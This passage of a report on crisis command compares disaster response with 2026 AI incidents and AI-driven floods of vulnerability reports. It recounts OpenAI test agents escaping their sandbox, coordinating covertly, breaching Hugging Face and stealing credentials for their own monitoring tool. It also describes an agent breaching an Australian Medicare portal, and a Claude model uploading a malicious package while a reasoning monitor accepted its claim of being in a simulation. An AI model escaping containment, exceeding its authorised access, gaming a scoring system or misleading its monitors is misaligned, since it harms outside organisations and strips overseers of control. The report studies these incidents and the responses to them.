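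Silence is also ambiguous when people report only problems. A pumping station that sends nothing may be working normally or may be under water. The state centre in Baton Rouge had this difficulty after Katrina, because the worst-hit places had no telephones. As a simple precaution, each site can send a short "no change" message at a fixed time, and a clerk can tick it off a list. The commander then hears only about the sites that didn't send one.

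### The directed telescope

A commander who doubts the summaries can send someone to look. The military historian Martin van Creveld called this the "directed telescope" in *Command in War* (1985). Standardised reports lose detail as they pass through many levels, so Napoleon also sent trusted officers to examine particular units, roads or enemy positions and report directly to him. They answered his own questions precisely and let him check what his generals told him.

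Asking one officer a specific question adds little to the load, unlike demanding more reports, because the answer takes only a few minutes to hear. It also works against uncertainty absorption, because the commander can ask the observer what they saw and how close they got.

Van Creveld's evidence comes from military history, where successful commanders attract more attention than unsuccessful ones who used the same method. The civilian cases are mixed. An observer is useful only if the leader believes them and they look in the right place. During Katrina, White House officials didn't trust Marty Bahamonde's accurate account, and the official who visited the Convention Center seems to have badly underestimated the crowd.

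The observer can also become a supervisor. Van Creveld describes American commanders in Vietnam circling in helicopters above a company in combat, stacked by rank, all watching the captain on the ground and wanting information from him. Prime Minister Kan's flight to Fukushima caused similar trouble on a smaller scale. Sending a junior officer with no power to give orders avoids much of this, as long as everyone knows the officer is there only to observe.

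### What changed after Katrina

Congress turned several lessons of the hurricane into law with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The Act made the head of FEMA the president's principal adviser on emergency management. Michael Brown had bypassed his own department to deal with the White House, and his successors could now do so officially. The Act also let FEMA send help without waiting for a state to ask, when necessary to save lives. This removes a step from the decision cycle, as pre-authorised actions do.

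The law made a new National Operations Center responsible for the federal government's overall picture of a disaster, and for ensuring that critical information reached decision-makers. This was a direct response to the emails nobody read on the night of the flood. But the previous centre already had much the same job, and staff can have that duty and still not know whom to telephone. A more practical change was keeping federal response teams ready to travel to a disaster, so that officials in Washington wouldn't again have to rely on one press officer in the city.

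Hurricane Maria tested the new arrangements in September 2017. It knocked out about 95 per cent of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites, and FEMA again struggled to find out what had happened and where supplies were. The reforms had done more to move information around the government than to obtain it from a place that couldn't communicate.

FEMA then introduced community lifelines, which became part of national doctrine in 2019. They divide the picture of a disaster into a few services that people depend on, originally seven:

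- safety and security
- food, water and shelter
- health and medical care
- energy
- communications
- transport
- hazardous materials

Staff give each item on the board a colour: green if it is stable, yellow or red if it is disrupted, and grey if its condition is unknown. A leader can read the whole board in a minute and ask about the red items.

Grey, which marks an unknown status, may be the most valuable colour. In 2005 the federal centre's false report about the levees had treated a lack of confirmation as good news. With lifelines, staff who don't know whether a hospital has power can mark the box grey, which shows the leader where to send an observer. The main danger is averaging, which hid the weak river wall in the flooded county. If nine hospitals have power and the tenth has a failing generator, a green or yellow box for the whole health system may hide the tenth.

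The reasoning behind lifelines is sensible, but it is still mostly doctrine. Experience from one hurricane to the next is a weak test because no two storms are alike. The closest experimental evidence comes from Van de Walle and colleagues, who found that summaries became a burden for coordinators who still had to read every message. A lifelines board is likely to help a leader who reads it in place of a 75-page situation report, but it adds to the reading if the leader still has to read the full report.

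## Do AI incidents move faster than a chain of command can respond?

A crisis caused by software can develop much faster than a flood. Software can take consequential steps faster than people can confer, so an organisation that waits for reports to go up and orders to come down may always act too late. The AI incidents of 2026 provide a first test of this argument. In the best-documented one, AI systems did serious damage within hours, but the people responsible for them took days to notice and had missed warnings for weeks before that.

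### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. The models worked as agents, programs that use a computer to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them in a test environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes an analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

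The timeline below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
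| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal file service until it failed | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
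| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own network | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, its investigators found some Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them. The companies had also been in touch three days earlier, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer at that point.

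### Hours for the agents, days for the people

Hugging Face's systems first leaked secret information to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July. The agents posted stolen passwords and keys on their message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

The people at OpenAI took much longer.

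| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the 27 June alert to the shutdown that began on 19 July | 22 days |
| From the discovery that agents controlled the file service to that shutdown | 14 days |
| From the first leak at Hugging Face to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 9 days |
| From the 19 July alert to the first stopped tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the first stopped tests to the shutdown of the last version found of the research model involved | 10 days |

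Only the fourth interval measures how quickly OpenAI could act once it was treating the agents' behaviour as an emergency. If an alert had reached the same staff at 16:07 on 11 July and they had taken just as long to respond, they would have stopped the agents at 21:41. By then the agents had stolen more passwords and a key to Hugging Face's private network. But they did not gain administrator access to the first group of machines until around midnight, and they downloaded the company's source code on 13 July. An ordinary human response, without an automatic shutdown, would have prevented much of the damage.

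No committee could have met in the 26 minutes between the first leak and the posting of the stolen passwords. The afternoon of 19 July also shows how far an incident can progress in a few hours. Within 2 hours 40 minutes of the alert, agents had begun reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. About an hour and a quarter later, they controlled the machine running the file service. At 17:34 they solved the test problem they had been working on, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests.

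The stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Unlike a flood that cuts telephone lines, an agent that can switch off an alarm could deliberately keep the people in charge uninformed.

The agents also worked at weekends. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, the last at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. We don't know whether this slowed the staff, but a centre with fewer people on duty at weekends takes longer to make decisions then, while software runs at the same speed.

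### Were OpenAI's leaders swamped, slow or blind?

The leaders mainly lacked information. OpenAI acknowledges that after the July outage, the people responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Below them, one team had seen the board in May, and the responders to the June alert had connected it to the hacking test. OpenAI's staff had the information weeks before the attack, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

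There is less evidence that anyone was overwhelmed by warnings. Four known warnings in eight weeks are not many, although they may have arrived among many false alarms. The difficulty for the on-call staff may instead have been that alerts about hacking are to be expected during a hacking test. Federal officials made a similar mistake during Hurricane Katrina, when they treated reports of flooding as typical of any hurricane.

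Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May observation and the June alert as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Some of the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. On 17 July OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but the agent could have belonged to any of many companies or criminals. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because two days earlier responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of a service and created an account for themselves. OpenAI repaired the weakness the agents had used and restricted their access to the service, but it did not yet understand how they were cooperating. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

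The response was also somewhat slow after staff recognised an emergency on 19 July, and they handled the immediate danger more successfully than the full clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the file service that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

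Most of this account depends on OpenAI's word. METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI had asked, so their analysis doesn't cover the decision in June or the response on 19 July. OpenAI also had reason to be careful about what it admitted, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week. But the report contains several facts that embarrass the company, which makes those facts more believable.

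Hugging Face coped better with much less information. It contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff could cancel stolen passwords and close off machines whether the attacker was a criminal, a government or a company's runaway test. When they tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained malicious code, so they used a model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those restrictions.

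### Who may stop a test?

After the incident, OpenAI decided to centralise its response. OpenAI says its new procedures will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how serious each kind is and which teams must be involved. They will also set out who is allowed to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

Part of OpenAI's plan gives more power to the people on duty, although the plan may look like the centralisation reflex that Boin and colleagues described in the Netherlands. The company's monitoring system reads the agents' written reasoning and records of their actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, the staff it calls can end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

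On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop. The federal crisis centre needed a rule like this in 2005, when it had no confirmation that the levees had broken and reported them intact. The rule also pre-authorises stopping a test, so nobody has to find an executive on a Sunday morning.

If staff meet both half-hour targets, they can pause the agents within an hour of an alert. If the monitoring system had flagged the leak at Hugging Face as soon as it happened, at 04:38, they would have paused the agents by 05:38. That would have been too late to stop the agents from posting the first passwords, but more than ten hours before they ran a command on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging,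 but it is easier to build an alarm for a known incident than for the next one. In November OpenAI added a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step of the cycle, but not the time before someone gives the order.

It makes sense to let junior staff stop a test but require senior approval to restart it, because a mistaken restart can harm people outside the company, while a mistaken pause only delays some research. The decision of 7 July was a restart, so requiring senior approval would at least have given leaders an occasion to ask what the agents had been doing. Crisis centres can't always divide authority this way, because stopping a train line or a hospital's computers can also hurt people.

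### A theft in under six hours

The Hugging Face agents were trying to do well in a test, and they spent much of their time on ways to deceive its scoring system. Criminals can give agents a simpler goal. In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, an update on how attackers use AI. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that one group of attackers carried out what Google called a "mass credential harvesting campaign" in less than six hours.

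Attackers who were probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. They then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions and used several agents to search for and collect passwords. The system fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet addresses without a human operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). It obtained thousands of passwords and other credentials.

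This is better evidence for the argument about speed. In the Cabinet Office's model day, ministers meet seven hours after the secretariat's first meeting, so the theft would be over before ministers met even if the secretariat's meeting started at the moment the theft began. A government would not normally call ministers together over one stolen set of passwords, but the same attack on fifty hospitals at once could do most of its damage before the first full national picture existed. The hospitals would have to rely on their own staff and on limits set in advance on what a stolen password can open.

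A company whose staff can stop an intrusion within an hour of an alert could still prevent much of a theft like this if the alert comes early. If agents take passwords at a steady rate for six hours, an alert after 30 minutes and a response an hour later would leave three quarters of the passwords safe. With the same one-hour response, an alert after five hours would leave none safe, because the agents would have taken them all by the time staff stopped the intrusion.

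### When millions of website owners can act for themselves

In October 2026 the public learned of two dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers had found them with help from AI models. Many people feared that attackers would also use AI and break into sites before owners could install fixes.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports counts of exploit attempts by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The company counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement on 21 October. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by early the next day. A crisis centre that collected reports every six hours could have missed nearly all of the increase until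 it was over.

The first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

Website owners didn't have to wait for a government to decide. On the day of the announcement, Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) described sites going offline while their administrators dealt with the flaws. Banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline. This fits the rule that whoever a decision mainly affects should make it. A bank's managers know what an hour offline will cost, and repairing their site doesn't require equipment that another bank needs.

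On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attack succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, told reporters that the flaws were harder to use than expected. When planning for the announcement, officials had expected attackers to move much faster. One security company had nevertheless built a working attack in less than a day. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* shows that the feared mass attack had still not been reported.

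The case shows that not every decision has to go to the top when attacks rise quickly. Officials had warning and time to plan, and owners had a repair they could install themselves. Local action still left gaps, because many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Nor does the case prove that local action defeated a machine-speed attack. The owners may have repaired their sites in time, or the flaws may have been too awkward to exploit on a large scale. It also counts as an AI incident only in a loose sense, because AI's main role was in finding the flaws.

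### Three months to reach the prime minister's office

Between about four and five one morning in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

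| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35 hours 30 minutes |
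| Staff confirm the weakness | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | About 19 September | 4 days |

The whole process took about 92 days, 83 of them before OpenAI sent the email. Even if Services Australia had phoned the prime minister's office the moment the email arrived, the news would have been nearly three months old. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long.

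OpenAI did not know about the breach until it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and it then responded slowly over the next four weeks. The delay mattered even though the agent had long since finished, because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime.

The email then went to an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public, an inbox that staff checked once a day. They missed it on the first day, and a weekend passed before they began to test whether the weakness was real. An automated message about a broken web page could reasonably wait for a daily check, but a company whose agent had broken into a government system should have telephoned a named official. Katrina's Spot Reports failed in much the same way when the centre emailed them to people who weren't reading their email.

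On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for the country's cyber security, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident and the risks of capable AI agents. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal 35 days earlier, and Services Australia did not receive OpenAI's email until 48 days after the notice.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the number of days. The table shows when reports on the two OpenAI incidents would have been due if each set of rules had been in force and covered them.

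| Rules | Time allowed | Hugging Face, discovered 20 July | Medicare, recorded by 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning that the model was involved | 25 July | 17 August |
| California | 15 days after discovery | 4 August | 27 August |

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident the day after it found the link, well within all of these limits. It told Australia about the Medicare breach two weeks after the last of those limits had passed.

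Some dangers have shorter deadlines. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 24 hours. Reports made within these deadlines can help officials warn other possible victims, investigate and prepare for a repeat, but the deadlines are too long for officials to help stop an attack like this while it is under way.

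A shorter reporting deadline would not help the authorities much, because it would still run from when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even with a one-hour deadline, the authorities would have learned of the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended.

The rules may also not cover such cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it is arguable whether the Act covers an internal test that attacks an outside company. Reports would go to officials in California, New York or Brussels, and none of the three sets of rules requires a company to tell the Australian government that its agent has broken into an Australian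 website.

### When does an incident become an emergency?

Reporting deadlines set when a company must notify a government, but not when the government should open its crisis centre. For floods, river gauges and warning levels serve this purpose. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with possibly catastrophic results. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among companies on how to escalate one.

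That was in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's plan for severity levels now fills part of the gap within that company. The incident also provides a real sequence of events for testing some thresholds.

| Possible threshold | When OpenAI's staff knew | Compared with the first leak at Hugging Face on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission | Late May | About six weeks before |
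| Agents take administrator control of an internal service | 5 July | Six days before |
| Agents break into another organisation | 20 July | Nine days after |
| Someone dies or suffers serious injury | Never | |

The second threshold looks best here. It would have given warning in time, and its condition is serious enough that it should be met less often than the first. A government that asked to hear about every agent that reached a forbidden web page would receive many unimportant reports. But this is one incident, and a good threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. In a faster case, such as Google's six-hour theft, agents might pass all of the technical thresholds in a single morning.

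Somani and colleagues recommend that companies define and rehearse their escalation steps, and that governments consider making reports compulsory. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The Hugging Face agents gained such control over machines at two companies, and people still shut them down. However, the agents had not copied themselves beyond reach or resisted being shut down, so this is not evidence that a later shutdown would be as easy.

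### A company is not a state

OpenAI had advantages on 19 July that a government would lack. It owned the models, the test and the computers, so its staff could stop everything without asking a court or another country. A minister facing the same agents would first have to find out who owned them and then persuade or compel the owner to act. If the agents were running on stolen machines in several countries, there might be no single owner to contact.

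Governments have powers that companies lack, such as ordering other businesses to disconnect. They also have duties that OpenAI didn't have when it had to stop its agents, such as keeping hospitals open, sharing out scarce engineers and telling a frightened public what to do. These duties take up most of a national crisis centre's work, and by early December 2026 no AI incident had tested such a centre in full. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, but by then the agent had been gone for months.

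The nearest comparison is a software failure that didn't involve AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, before any national crisis centre could have helped. But airlines, hospitals and banks spent days recovering, often with staff restarting machines by hand, leaving time for British officials to meet in COBR to deal with the disruption.

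## What happens when AI multiplies the reports a central body receives?

AI can overload an organisation even in a week when nothing urgent happens. If a program can write a convincing report in minutes and a person needs hours to check it, the backlog grows. Software flaws are the best-measured example, because a public catalogue gives each known flaw a number, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so anyone can count them.

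The number of CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws. It had counted 100,222 by that afternoon (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

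According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and this share has stayed steady. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google's analysts count far fewer exploited flaws, but their figure is also rising. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The people who process the reports therefore can't dismiss the increase as noise.

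Software companies also have more to repair. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, quoted Microsoft's forecast that its batches of fixes would "continue trending larger for some time". Anthropic also reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many fixes as usual.

### The database that stopped analysing everything

The US National Vulnerability Database is the nearest thing to a central body for software flaws. Its staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry, so that companies could decide what to fix first. NIST (2026) reports that they did this for nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind.

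NIST could not have caught up in 2026. VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws, or about 316 a day. At 42,000 a year, NIST would process 115 a day, so the backlog would grow by about 200 a day. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

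On 15 April NIST introduced a triage rule. Staff now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software (The Hacker News, 2026). Other flaws still appear in the database, but with the label "lowest priority" and no date for analysis. NIST also moved almost all of its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

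This is filtering in Miller's sense, and NIST did well to publish the rule, because a hospital that depends on an obscure program knows it must assess the flaws itself or email NIST for help. But NIST concedes that the rule has gaps. A flaw enters the exploited group only after someone has used it in an attack, which is too late for the first victims. NIST also shortened the waiting list by moving the backlog into a new category without analysing the flaws in it, so the list's length is no longer a good measure of how well NIST is coping.

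### Accurate reports can take longer to handle

Much of the world's software depends on free components that small teams maintain, often as volunteers. One is curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week in September 2025, and that each took hours or days to assess. In the newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026), he described getting about ten reports a day during one stretch of October 2026.

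If each report takes three hours of work, the earlier rate would require about ten hours a week. Ten reports a day would require 210 hours a week, or 30 from each of the seven team members, before they wrote any new code.

The first wave of AI-written vulnerability reports was mostly nonsense. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. On 1 February 2026, the curl project stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send rubbish. The reports came back anyway, but now they were usually accurate.

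More accurate reports increased the workload, because a maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes but may need hours to work out whether a real fault endangers anyone. Many of the new reports describe combinations of settings that nobody would use in practice. Others are duplicates, because several people have run the same tools on the same code. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because some describe real dangers and users would be left exposed.

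On 26 October curl began asking people to post minor reports in public and to send only high and critical ones privately. Over the previous few years, staff could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of reports below high. If that holds, ten private reports a day would become one. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that the total work doesn't shrink, although more people can share it, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Stenberg thinks the team had little choice because its main members were close to their limit.

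Google used to pay outsiders for finding flaws in its open-source products, but it stopped accepting their reports after invalid AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers, as Markovic (2026) describes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Closing the channel resembles Miller's escape response. It frees the reviewers' time, but a researcher with a genuine warning has one less place to send it.

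The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers once owed quick replies because a report contained rare knowledge and the sender kept it secret. Now maintainers and attackers can both find the same flaws with AI, and the hard part is telling which are real. Valsorda thinks attackers probably have this problem too. That may be one reason the exploited share has not risen.

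### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows where reports pile up. The project started in April 2026 and uses Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source part, and the figures below are for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
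| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The security firms have reviewed about one finding in six, and maintainers have fixed about one in eight of those they received. Hiring more reviewers would therefore move much of the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic has already begun to move it by sending maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything.

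Critics give a lower figure for fixes. Anthropic also keeps a ledger that records the status of individual findings, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 217 are marked as fixed and 4,866 as reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure" and points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 629 counts every fix that maintainers have released, while 217 counts only findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck ended its critique by advertising its own products. The larger figure is fairer to Anthropic, but it still leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a fix, some of them reported only weeks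 earlier.

The outside firms and the maintainers also mean different things by a real flaw. The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they count any fault that exists, including duplicates and faults that nobody intends to fix. Curl's maintainers asked whether a fault puts users at risk. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, they decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and they had not settled the other nine. An organisation that receives thousands of reports needs to know which faults put users at risk.

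### Why four alarms in five can be false

Suppose a filter has to find the 1,400 reports, out of 100,000, that describe flaws attackers will exploit. If it classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it flags 1,330 of those 1,400. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,600, which is 4,930 reports.

share of flags that are real = 1,330 ÷ (1,330 + 4,930) = 21%

Only about one flag in five is correct, even though the filter is 95 per cent accurate, because harmless reports far outnumber dangerous ones. The filter still saves a great deal of work. If checking a report takes an hour and a person works 2,000 hours a year, checking all 100,000 reports would take fifty people a year, while checking the 6,260 flagged ones would take about three. But those three would spend most of their time on false alarms, and the filter would have discarded 70 flaws that attackers will use.

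Improving the filter has different effects depending on which kind of mistake it reduces.

| Right about reports that matter | Right about harmless reports | Real flaws missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 70 | 4,930 | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 14 | 4,930 | 22% |
| 95% | 99% | 70 | 986 | 57% |
| 99% | 99% | 14 | 986 | 58% |

Staff who complain of false alarms will want the third row, but people whose systems contain a missed flaw will want the second.

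A second filter could check the 6,260 flags. If it were also right 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 84 per cent of the flags it kept would be real. But the number of missed flaws would almost double, to about 137. If both filters tend to make the same mistakes, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

Real filters are also hard to test, because nobody knows which flaws attackers will use until they use them. Severity ratings are a poor guide when the sender chooses them. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends using evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is, and how much the business depends on it. The organisation that runs the software holds most of that information,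 so a central database can do only part of the filtering.

### Seven test runs in 481 million

AI companies have the same problem when they check what their own agents have done. After OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems.

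A fourth incident had happened in January. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that, to publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model writes and does. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and the January incident was among them. A more accurate filter would not have caught it in July, because its transcript was not among those being filtered.

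In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether there were any other incidents. These are good questions to ask about any review, since even a large number of records gives little indication of which ones are missing.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Reading those at one minute each would take one person working full time about 77 years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

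Those incidents involved seven test runs, about one in 69 million transcripts. When real cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. If the second scan had wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless transcripts, staff would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find the seven real cases.

A filter can also fail on the case that matters most. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. This monitor would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because it accepted the model's claim that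 the setting was simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filter calculation assumes that the 5 per cent of cases missed are random, but a filter that relies on a suspect's own account will tend to miss those with the most convincing stories.

Haste affected the conclusions as well as the search. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a slower analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and that its own claims about their beliefs had been too strong.

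### How much of this applies to a crisis centre?

Curl's maintainers and duty officers in a flood both receive reports faster than they can settle them. Several reports describe the same problem, and senders mark too many as urgent.

But the maintainers have more time than a crisis centre. Curl's team stopped work on its pending reports for a few days in October to finish a new release, according to Stenberg, and NIST had a backlog for two years while people went on using its database. Most flaws are still worth fixing a month after somebody reports them. A crisis centre that put aside requests for boats for a few days would be too late to rescue the people who sent them. A maintainer can also check a report by running the program again, whereas a flood centre has to send someone to the river wall.

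The mix of reports is also different, because many of the people who ask for help in a flood need it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports need action from the centre. A filter that is right 95 per cent of the time flags 285 of them and 35 others, so nearly nine flags in ten are real. The 35 false alarms would be a much smaller problem than the 15 missed requests. Now suppose that residents' AI assistants send 10,000 reports, of which the same 300 need action. The filter still misses 15, but it flags 770 reports, and only 37 per cent of them are real. This scenario is speculative, but responders in Haiti in 2010 already had more messages than they could read critically, even though residents had to write those themselves.

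Software also has no single commander. Each project decides about its own flaws, so a backlog at curl doesn't delay repairs to another program, but nobody can order reviewers from a quiet project to help a busy one. NIST is central, but it only provides information, and companies can install a fix without waiting for its score. Under centralised crisis command, by contrast, people may be unable to act until the centre has decided.

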